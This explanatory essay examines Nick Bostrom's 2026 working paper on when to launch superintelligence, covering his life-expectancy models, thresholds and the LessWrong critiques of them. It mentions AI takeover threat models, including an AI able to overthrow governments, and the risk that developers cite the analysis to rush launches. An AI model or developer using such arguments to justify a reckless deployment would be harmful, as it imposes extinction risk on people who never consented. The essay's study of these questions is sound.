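# When to Develop Superintelligence, and Whether to Publish the Analysis

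## What is the question about timing, and why did it become a dispute?

The question about timing is how long people should wait to start using superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, if they could choose the date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) studied this with mathematical models in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, from the standpoint of people now alive. In many of the cases he modeled, the best course is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully releasing it, even when there is a high chance that the release kills everyone. Readers have since argued about whether his analysis is right and whether he should have published it in the form he did.

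In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as any intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom draws no sharp line between the two because his reasoning doesn't depend on where it falls. He also treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single event, the launch, when someone deploys the system at full scale. He grants that there may instead be a long series of smaller deployments, and expects the same considerations to apply.

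### What waiting buys and what it costs

Waiting gives researchers more time to make the system safe, which should lower the chance of disaster at launch. But people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom puts the toll at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. He expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Other dangers, such as war and new bioweapons, also persist, and he thinks the background risk to civilisation will probably grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear.

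Those 62 million deaths count against waiting only if an earlier launch would have led to an earlier cure. Most of the case for hurrying depends on this forecast about medicine. The deaths would still count if the cures came some time after the launch, because delaying the launch by a year would also delay the cures by a year. They would not count if a cure came by some other route, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date could move considerably later if ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, produced effective anti-ageing therapies.

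People were asking when to develop superintelligence long before the technology existed. The mathematician I. J. Good opened a 1964 paper by saying that human survival depends on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) takes this to mean that Good feared humanity would otherwise destroy itself. Bostrom's 2003 paper weighed whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. Superintelligence now looks nearer. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government at 1 in 3 within a year if nobody slows down. He wants the AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until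 they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

### The quantities and the values

*Catastrophe probability*, often called P(doom) in the field, is the chance that a launch kills everyone. Suppose it is 20% for a launch today and each year of safety work halves the remaining risk. Then it is 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. The first year of waiting removes ten percentage points of risk and the third removes only two and a half, while ordinary deaths continue at much the same pace. At some point another year of waiting does more harm than good, so there can be a best date to launch. Nobody has measured the starting risk or the rate of safety progress, so Bostrom tries a wide range of both.

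*Mortality hazard* is the yearly rate at which people die. If a person's hazard never changed, their life expectancy would be one divided by that hazard. A hazard of 2.5% a year gives 40 years, which is Bostrom's round figure for the average time a person alive today has left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at roughly 0.07% a year, and someone who always kept that rate could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence would have this result.

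Holding the hazard constant simplifies the mathematics but biases the answer slightly, because it makes the first years of a wait look deadlier in the models than they would be. Applied to eight billion people, an annual hazard of 2.5% implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's own daily figure implies. Most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, and a constant hazard moves some of those deaths forward.

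The two sides of the trade-off involve different kinds of danger, which Bostrom called state risk and step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If a family lives under an unstable cliff and can leave only by a damaged bridge, the cliff is a *state risk*, because the total chance that it falls on them grows with each night they stay. Crossing the bridge is a *step risk*, which they take once. They can reduce it by repairing the bridge first, but they have to live under the cliff while they do. In the timing problem, disease, ageing and war correspond to the cliff, and launching superintelligence corresponds to crossing the bridge.

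How long a delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk depends on whose lives count. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome matters only insofar as it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, all possible future people count, including those whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and that launching superintelligence would immediately end ordinary deaths. About 620 million people would die during the delay, while the lower risk would save 80 million expected lives among the eight billion people alive today. If only existing people count, the delay would lose more lives than it saves. But if humanity's survival would lead to 100 billion more births, the lower risk would save another billion expected lives, and the delay would be worth it on the impersonal view.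 In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and argued that even very long delays can be justified if they make survival more likely.

### The ban Bostrom starts from

Bostrom opens the 2026 paper with an opposing proposal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argue that creating superintelligence would mean almost certain doom, and they urge nations to enforce a global ban. Bostrom describes the ban as covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. He also mentions people who are far less pessimistic but still want an indefinite moratorium, because they think even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation is too much to impose on the whole species.

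Bostrom responds to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is going to die anyway. But this changes the meaning of "everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares mean that all people die together and leave nobody behind, while Bostrom means that each person dies in turn, as people always have, and children and grandchildren carry on. Someone who counts only the years that existing people lose can treat these as the same kind of loss, but someone who also cares whether there is a next generation can't. Bostrom also counts only existing people's years when he compares a launch to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

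The two positions are also closer in one respect than the slogans suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom writes in a footnote to his paper that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. If he reads them correctly, the disagreement is over how long to wait and what the wait would achieve.

### Why this author surprised his readers

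Bostrom's case for launching early at high risk drew more notice than it would have from a technology investor, because he had spent more than two decades warning about catastrophe. According to Burning Shore's *Existential* (2026), he defined the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. It means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. He also founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where researchers studied such risks until it closed. Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) dates the closure to April 2024.

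His book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide public. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, counts Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman among his admirers, and recalls that in 2019 he called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about the new paper in his newsletter and introduced him as an academic who acquainted many people with the ideas of superintelligence and AI risk (Clark (2026), *Import AI 445*).

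Strictly speaking, Bostrom hadn't contradicted himself. In the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, he named the reduction of existential risk as our principal moral priority, but added "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In 2026 he asked what follows from a different perspective. Readers were puzzled that he had chosen to work out that perspective at such length, with so little sign that he thought it incomplete. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said they would normally be wary of criticising one of the earliest and clearest thinkers on AI risk, but called the argument wrong.

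### What the paper covers, and what he left out

Bostrom posted the full text on 12 February 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He also put a PDF on his own website. The PDF gives only the year, but it was online by the next morning, when LessWrong user Julian Bradshaw (2026) linked to it in *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Both copies are labelled "working paper, version 1.0", meaning a draft that the author circulates and may still revise. In the PDF, Bostrom thanks ten people for comments.

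The subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, describes two limits on the paper's scope. "Existing people" refers to the person-affecting view; Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work. "Mundane" considerations are those that most educated modern people would not find outlandish once they accept the technology as a premise. Bostrom calls the rest "arcane", including simulation theory (the idea that we may be living inside a computer simulation), the possible moral status of digital minds, aliens, theology, and trade between superintelligences. He regards these as relevant and important, but set them aside because they are harder to deal with and would obscure simpler points.

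Some of the omissions could change the answer. For instance, if digital minds can suffer, a launch might create far more beings with a stake in the outcome than there are humans, and a count of human life-years leaves them out.

He put a warning at the head of the LessWrong text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He advised readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers and the formal apparatus", said that the impersonal analysis "might never get done", and stressed that finding the best date all things considered would require important factors he had not covered. The PDF has no such note on its opening page. He also wrote in the PDF that it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but on LessWrong he called this "plausible", which is the better word because the claim depends on two numbers nobody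 has measured.

### Two separate disputes

One dispute is about whether the analysis is right, and part of it concerns values. Bradshaw thought the paper's biggest weaknesses were that Bostrom gave too little weight to how much people care about the survival of the species, apart from their own and their families' lives, and that he ignored outcomes worse than extinction. Another part is empirical: how fast safety research can reduce the risk, whether medicine could lengthen lives without superintelligence, and whether anyone could start a pause at the right moment and later end it. Better models and evidence can narrow these disagreements, but evidence can't settle how much future generations should count.

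The other dispute is about publication, and people can take either side whatever they think of the mathematics. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, an accurate article on how to open a common make of lock helps burglars as well as householders who want a better lock. A developer could likewise use a correct proof that existing people gain from an early launch as a respectable reason to rush, even if it had no intention of pausing at the end. A mistaken analysis would not be an information hazard in this sense, but it could do the same damage if it were persuasive.

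One critic in the LessWrong discussion expected people to cite the paper as loose support for acceleration and mention its narrow assumptions only when someone objected. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He was isolating one element of a complicated ethical question to see what it implies, which he called standard practice in academic philosophy. He had also written in the paper that its discussion does not by itself imply any particular policy.

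The argument sometimes appeared without that caveat. Four days after the LessWrong post, Clark summarised the paper fairly in his newsletter and included Bostrom's case for a late pause, but his heading was "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

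## Why did Bostrom compare superintelligence to risky surgery?

Bostrom offered surgery as a replacement for the comparison to Russian roulette, which he thinks is misplaced. In Russian roulette, a player puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his own head and pulls the trigger. The lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied the comparison to AI in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. They wrote that even if developers managed to give some AI systems benevolent goals, humanity would be playing "with a live round in almost every chamber".

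Hunt and Yampolskiy put the odds so high because they believe nobody can control an AI that can improve itself. To control it, people would have to explain and predict its choices, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. But predicting what a far more intelligent system will do would take intelligence equal to its own. They urged a pause and wrote that there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence".

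Bostrom compared superintelligence to risky surgery because he thinks people who hold off on developing it are going to die too. Saying there is "no hurry" implies that waiting is safe, much like refusing to play Russian roulette. He asks readers to picture a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it rises slowly and the risk accumulates. The operation brings a much higher risk of dying at once, but a patient who survives it gains many years in better health.

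The patient's decision depends on how much risk they will tolerate, how they value later years against earlier ones, how much better life would be after the surgery, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. Bostrom finds a parallel for each in the decision about when to develop superintelligence, where safety research corresponds to the better surgeon.

Surgery and Russian roulette can carry the same odds of death and still call for opposite choices. With bullets in five of a revolver's six chambers, playing is absurd if a survivor gets only the 40 years they would have had anyway. But if survival brings 1,400 years, the average outcome is about 233 years, nearly six times what the player gets by refusing. Roulette offers no such gain, and Bostrom's disagreement with Hunt and Yampolskiy is mostly about whether superintelligence does.

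### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a model that has only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Waiting for a safer launch comes in later models. Without a launch, the average person has 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, the average person has 1,400 years, and if it fails, everyone dies immediately. Write *x* for the catastrophe probability. Launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy when

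(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

The 97.1% figure is the probability of catastrophe at which launching and not launching give the same life expectancy. At a 20% risk, launching gives an average of 1,120 years. The average falls to 140 years at 90% and 42 at 97%. At 99% it is 14, so the patient should refuse the operation. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, could therefore accept the surgery comparison and all of Bostrom's other numbers and still oppose launching today.

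Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the global median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and rounding the difference. This is probably somewhat low, because childhood deaths pull down life expectancy at birth, and people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood. The error hardly matters here, since using 45 years would lower the break-even risk only to 96.8%.

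The 1,400-year life expectancy is based on the 0.07% yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties. Bostrom gives a range of 0.05% to 0.08% for that rate, which corresponds to 2,000 to 1,250 years. Most deaths at that age have external causes, so the estimate describes people who no longer age but can still die in, for example, a car crash. He calls the estimate conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out more radical possibilities such as uploading minds to computers and keeping backup copies.

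The estimate is conservative only if medicine stops ageing and nothing else goes badly wrong for centuries. Suppose that after a successful launch there were a 0.1% chance each year of some other disaster that killed everyone. Life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 580. The break-even risk would still be about 93%, because 580 years is much longer than 40.

### The general condition

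Bostrom also gives a version that allows for other lifespans and for changes in how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard before a launch and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful one. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be positive weights for the quality of a year of life before and after. Because life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, a person who never sees a launch can expect a quality-weighted life of *q*₀/*m*₀, and a launch offers (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

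*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

With equal quality of life and hazards of 1/40 and 1/1,400, this gives the same 97.1% as before. If a launch changes neither the hazard nor the quality of life, as in Russian roulette, the right-hand side is zero and no risk is worth taking.

Bostrom works out the break-even risk for two lifespans and three levels of quality:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
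|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the 60-year case, superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing turns out to be harder to treat than Bostrom hopes. The break-even risk then falls to a third, which is twice the risk of Russian roulette with one bullet. But a reader who expects this outcome and puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% should oppose launching today unless life afterwards would be much better. The 97% figure therefore mostly reflects a forecast about medicine and is not an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is.

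The formula also depends only on the ratio between the two lifespans, so a heart patient with six months left who could gain seventeen and a half years has the same break-even risk of 97.1%. But if the operation fails, that patient loses six months, while the average person alive today would lose 40 years, so the heart patient comparison makes the choice look easier than it is. A closer medical comparison would be a healthy person in their early thirties considering an operation that stops ageing but kills 97 out of 100 patients.

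### What the 97% was meant to show

One commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post complained that the 1,400 years seemed arbitrary and could just as well have been a million or a billion. Bostrom agreed that he had "picked somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy rises even at quite high levels of AI risk, because he had seen some opponents of AI state or imply the opposite.

The simple model gives stranger results as the promised lifespan grows. With a million years after a successful launch, the break-even risk is 99.996%, so life expectancy would rise even if humanity had only a 1-in-25,000 chance of surviving. Longer lifespans push the break-even risk still closer to 100%, because an enormous outcome can dominate an average even when it is very unlikely. Bostrom answers that his later models count distant years for less and give each extra year diminishing value, and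 that in those models even a billion-year lifespan makes an immediate launch best only in extreme cases.

He also objected when a commenter wrote that the model treats a 97% risk as acceptable. He replied that it shows only that launching increases life expectancy up to that level of risk, and that calling the risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The distinction is sound, because at a 97% risk the average of 42 years combines a 97% chance of dying today with a 3% chance of living for many centuries, and a person can reasonably prefer 40 ordinary years. But Bostrom himself headed his table of these results "Acceptable AI-risk" and wrote in the abstract that even high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting".

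### One patient or everyone

Failed heart surgery kills one person, usually someone who agreed to the operation, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence kills everyone, including people who never agreed to it. A commenter on Bostrom's post thought this difference made the comparison useless, and asked what parent would take such a risk with their children's lives.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related complaint that Bostrom's analysis in effect lets a social planner choose the date of the operation while ignoring the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can still analyse the trade-offs to help them make it. He thinks the same analysis is useful for AI, whoever ought to decide. This answers the charge that the model takes the decision away from people, but eight billion people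 who disagree can't each choose when superintelligence is developed. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects most people would immediately reject the offer of a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe, though he cites no survey.

Even if everyone consented, a launch would still differ from surgery because it puts everyone at risk together. If surgeons operated on all eight billion people separately, with a 20% risk of death each time, about 1.6 billion would die and 6.4 billion would live. A launch with a 20% probability of catastrophe has the same expected number of deaths, but it carries a one in five chance that nobody survives. The surgeons could also stop after the first hundred deaths and work out what they were doing wrong, whereas nobody would be left to learn from a launch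 that killed everyone.

Bostrom's model counts these two cases as equal because it adds up only the expected years of life for existing people. He agrees that people have preferences about whether the world ends, but told Kulveit that those preferences belong in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off. So he has not yet answered this part of the objection, and the surgery comparison holds only for readers willing to set aside humanity's survival.

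### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Another commenter built an argument on a footnote where Bostrom writes that the catastrophe probability could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people.

If the second version is applied to eight billion people, 7.76 billion die and the other 240 million go on to live 1,400 years each. That makes 336 billion years of life, compared with 320 billion if everyone lives out their 40 years. Under the simple model, the killing is therefore an improvement, but the commenter expected nearly everyone to find it morally reprehensible.

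The commenter then argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than killing 97% of people for certain. If 3% are sure to survive, they can have children and carry on much of what humans value, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody to do so. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should therefore prefer the killing to the gamble, and since the killing is horrible, they should reject the gamble too. To forestall objections, the commenter allowed for choosing the survivors at random, or choosing whole groups of family and friends so that nobody outlives the people they love.

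Bostrom gave two reasons for treating the cases differently even if their consequences were the same. Killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. And although a lottery gives everyone an equal chance, its results are very unequal, which matters to some egalitarians. The commenter admitted having overlooked the inequality of results but did not think it made the gamble acceptable.

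The difference between killing people and allowing progress has some force when a government merely declines to stop a launch. It has much less when a company launches a system that it believes will probably kill everyone, because the company is doing the dangerous thing itself. The point about equality is also weak here, because if the gamble does produce equal results, it will most likely be because everyone dies.

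The argument doesn't find an error in Bostrom's arithmetic, and he had already said that the model doesn't show a 97% risk is acceptable. But it does show that life expectancy alone can't justify a launch, even at lower risks. At a 20% risk, the equivalent deal is to kill 1.6 billion people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, and few people would agree to that either.

### If only some people get the long life

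In the simple model, everyone who survives a launch gets 1,400 years of life. A commenter on Bostrom's post doubted this because rich people might keep the treatments for themselves, some countries might be shut out, and therapies might spread slowly. The commenter asked whether we would still want to risk everything if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefited.

In that case the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 40.0005 years (the commenter misplaced a zero and wrote 40.00005), and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 1 in 78,000. Less extreme inequality would lower the average much less. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and everyone else kept 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. If only one in a hundred got 1,400 years, the break-even risk would be 25%.

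These averages don't show how unevenly the benefits could be shared. If only one person in ten gains extra years of life, the other nine still face the same chance of dying in a catastrophe. For them, the launch is like Russian roulette rather than surgery, and their break-even risk is zero unless superintelligence improves their lives in other ways.

Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in a successful launch, might gain more than others. He leaves such questions out because they concern who launches and how, more than when. But access also affects the best time to launch, because it determines how many existing people a launch would save. Bostrom is more cautious about medicine developed before superintelligence, noting that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. A superintelligence might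 speed up both steps, but he doesn't model how long they would take after a launch.

### Outcomes worse than death

The worst result in the simple model is death, which counts as zero years. The LessWrong user cousin_it argued that this leaves out an outcome much worse than extinction, in which AI leads to large numbers of people living in servitude they can never escape. He thinks this is likely if powerful people succeed in making AI obey them, since they would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

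Another commenter replied that servitude has an economic purpose only while human labour is useful, so it would have none once machines did everything better. The commenter added that merely selfish owners might help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. Cousin_it answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant, and that history has many ugly examples. Neither side had evidence about how people would behave with that much power, so the exchange does little to show how likely such an outcome is.

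Another commenter thought these outcomes were among the "arcane" considerations Bostrom deliberately set aside. Someone else objected that fates worse than death happen every day. The objection seems right about political servitude, which requires no exotic assumptions. The medicine Bostrom imagines could also keep a prisoner alive as easily as a free person.

His general condition requires positive quality weights, so it can't represent this, but the simple model is easy to extend. Suppose a launch can't kill anyone, and the only bad outcome is 1,400 years of a life as bad as the good outcome is good. The break-even risk of that outcome is about 49%, half the break-even risk of death. If the bad life were ten times as bad as the good one is good, it would be about 9%. A full comparison would also have to count the chance of lasting tyranny without superintelligence, which would raise these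 break-even risks.

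## How long does the basic model say to wait?

Bostrom's next model adds the option to wait, as a cautious heart patient might wait for a better surgeon instead of accepting the operation today or refusing it for good. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the probability starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years.

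### Life before and after the launch

A person's expected remaining life has two parts, the years before the launch and the years after it. Bostrom keeps the hazards from the simpler model, so *m*₀ is 1/40 a year before a launch and *m*₁ is 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. At a constant hazard, the chance of still being alive after *t* years is *e*^(−*m*₀*t*), where *e* is about 2.718, so it is 78% after ten years. Because some people die while waiting, the average person lives through (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ of the waiting years, or 8.8 of the first ten.

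The catastrophe probability falls at a steady rate:

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × *e*^(−*kt*).

Here *P*₀ is the probability for a launch today, and *k* is the speed of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 0.105. This value is slightly more than 0.10 because the risk in the model falls continuously rather than in yearly steps. Bostrom lets the speed vary in later models.

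To gain anything from a launch, a person has to live until it happens and then survive it. Someone who does both can expect another 1/*m*₁ = 1,400 years. For a launch after *t* years, expected remaining life is therefore

*L*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))/*m*₁.

The first term grows as the wait gets longer. The second term contains the trade-off, because waiting raises the chance of surviving the launch but lowers the chance of living until then.

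### The risk at which waiting stops paying

The best date comes when a little more waiting gains exactly as much as it costs. Measured per year, extra waiting cuts the catastrophe probability by *kP*, and each point removed is a better chance at 1,400 years. People also get to live through the wait, which adds one year per year. Against this, a fraction *m*₀ of them die before the launch, and each loses a chance of 1 − *P* at the 1,400 years. Gain and cost are equal when

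*kP*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

Solving for *P* gives the threshold

*P** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

If today's risk, *P*₀, is above *P**, people should wait until it falls to *P**, which takes ln(*P*₀/*P**)/*k* years. If it is at or below *P**, they should launch at once. With no safety progress, *k* is zero and the threshold is 97.1%, the break-even risk from the launch-now-or-never model.

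If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold for launching is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. Reaching it takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. The threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, so in both cases the launch goes ahead with nearly a one in five chance that everyone dies.

A commenter who programmed the model for the LessWrong discussion gave an even starker example. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% yearly progress, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, which gives a life expectancy of 774 years. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to about 6%, but by then 63% of the people alive today would have died in the model, and life expectancy would fall to about 507 years.

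### How much the exact date matters

In the case of 20% risk and 10% progress, life expectancy changes very little over the first few years of waiting:

| Wait | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 1,120 years |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 years |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 1,118 years |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094 years |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1,023 years |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 844 years |

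Waiting the ideal eight months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting five years instead lowers that life expectancy by about 2% but cuts the remaining risk of extinction by more than a third. Although the formula gives a precise date, a person who cares even modestly about anything besides their own lifespan could easily prefer a later one.

The length of life after a launch also matters less here than in the choice between now and never. If people could live forever after a successful launch, the best wait would fall only from eight months to five. The answer changes substantially only if the benefit is much smaller. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to just 60, the threshold would be 6.4% and the best wait almost 11 years.

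The constant mortality hazard matters a great deal, because it is more than three times today's death rate of about 0.775% a year. When the hazard varies over time, the same threshold formula holds with *m*₀ replaced by the hazard at that moment. At 0.775% the threshold is 6.2%, and risk takes 11 years to fall that far from 20%. The hazard would rise as the people now alive aged during the wait, but even at 1% the best wait is almost nine years. So with realistic death rates for the next decade, the best wait in this case is closer to ten years than to eight months. The error is this large because the starting risk of 20% is just above the threshold in the original model.

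### Why middling progress gives the longest waits

Bostrom calculated the best wait for seven starting risks and seven rates of safety progress. These are some of his results, with one cell corrected:

| Yearly safety progress | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years |
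| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The corrected cell is for 95% risk and 1% progress. Bostrom's table has 14.3 years there, the same as the neighbouring cell for 80% risk. The commenter who programmed the model noticed that it should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same figure. The mistake doesn't affect Bostrom's other results, but it hid one of the longest waits in the table.

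Waits are short when safety progress is very slow or very fast. If safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, the deaths during a wait usually outweigh the reduction in risk. Waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is above 69%, so with a 50% risk people should launch immediately. If safety work cuts the risk by 90% a year, the threshold is only 1%, but the risk falls from 50% to that level in under two years. The longest waits come at intermediate rates, when waiting is worthwhile but reaching the threshold takes a long time.

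Under the model's assumptions, if the risk starts at 50%, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when safety progress is 7.6% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the longest is about 3.3 years, at 24% progress. For higher risks, the longest waits occur at rates between 1% and 10%, which Bostrom's table skips. With 80% risk and 2.5% progress, for example, the best wait is about 20 years. Bostrom concludes that waits are typically under ten years unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. This is true of the table, but the actual wait depends on how fast safety research really moves.

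### Counting later years for less

So far, the model has counted a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about what happens to them far in the future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts for about half as much as a year today. This rate covers only pure impatience, because the model's mortality hazard already accounts for the chance that people die before they can enjoy later benefits.

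Discounting enters the mathematics exactly as an extra hazard would, because both shrink the value of later years by a fixed percentage. Adding a discount rate *d* to both *m*₀ and *m*₁ leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the threshold becomes

*P** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *d* + *k*).

At 3%, with 10% safety progress, the threshold falls from 18.6% to 15.1%. The best wait lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years if it starts at 50%.

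Discounting makes people wait longer because it reduces what they gain from a successful launch. Without discounting, success offers 1,400 years of life instead of 40, or 35 times as much. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth 32.6 present years and the 40 are worth 18.2, so success offers less than twice what people already have. With less to gain, it makes sense to be more careful about risking the life they have.

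Discounting has its largest effect when safety progress is slow. With 50% risk and 1% annual progress, it changes the best course from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With 80% risk and 0.1% progress, the table gives a wait of 612 years. At the model's death rate, only about 1,800 of today's eight billion people would live that long, so this amounts to never launching. In the corrected version of Bostrom's first table, the best course is to wait more than 25 years or never launch in 4 of the 49 combinations, and at a 3% discount rate this rises to 12. All of them assume safety progress of 1% a year or less. Bostrom's claim that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high therefore holds only if safety progress is faster than 1% a year.

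### A better life after the launch

Bostrom next brings back the quality weights from the launch-now-or-never model and counts in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If a year after the launch is *Q* times as good as a year before it, the threshold is

*P** = (*m*₀ + *d* − (*m*₁ + *d*)/*Q*)/(*m*₀ + *d* + *k*).

A larger *Q* raises the threshold, so people should accept more risk and launch sooner. With the 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the threshold at 10% safety progress is 24.7%. If the starting risk is 20%, the best course is to launch immediately instead of waiting 2.6 years. If it is 50%, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7.

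Further improvements in quality have less and less effect. In the 50% case, life ten times as good shortens the wait to 4.1 years, but even infinitely good life would shorten it only to 3.6. The threshold can never exceed (*m*₀ + *d*)/(*m*₀ + *d* + *k*), which is 34% here. Once life after the launch is good enough, the years before it hardly count, and only the chance of reaching it alive matters. If another year of safety work raises that chance by more than ordinary deaths and impatience reduce its value, people should wait, however good that life would be.

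Without discounting, better quality makes very little difference, because the prize is already 35 times as large as what people have. Doubling quality shortens the wait in the 20% case from 8.1 months to 6.4.

If life improves enough after the launch, discounting makes the best launch date earlier instead of later. An impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin, and this can outweigh the smaller prize. In the formula, the effect reverses at *Q* = 1 + (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*k*. Life after the launch has to be only 23% better with 10% safety progress, but 3.4 times as good with 1% progress. Bostrom's tables, in which life is twice as good, show both effects. As the discount rate rises from 1.5% to 5%, the best wait falls from 7.7 to 5.7 years with 50% risk and 10% progress, but rises from 21.9 to 31.4 years with 80% risk and 1% progress.

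### When extra years are worth less and less

In the models so far, 1,400 years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way. He thinks few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even with a $10,000 bonus for heads. Ten more years probably mean more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390.

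He represents this with a standard formula from economics called constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). The value of *x* discounted QALYs is

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

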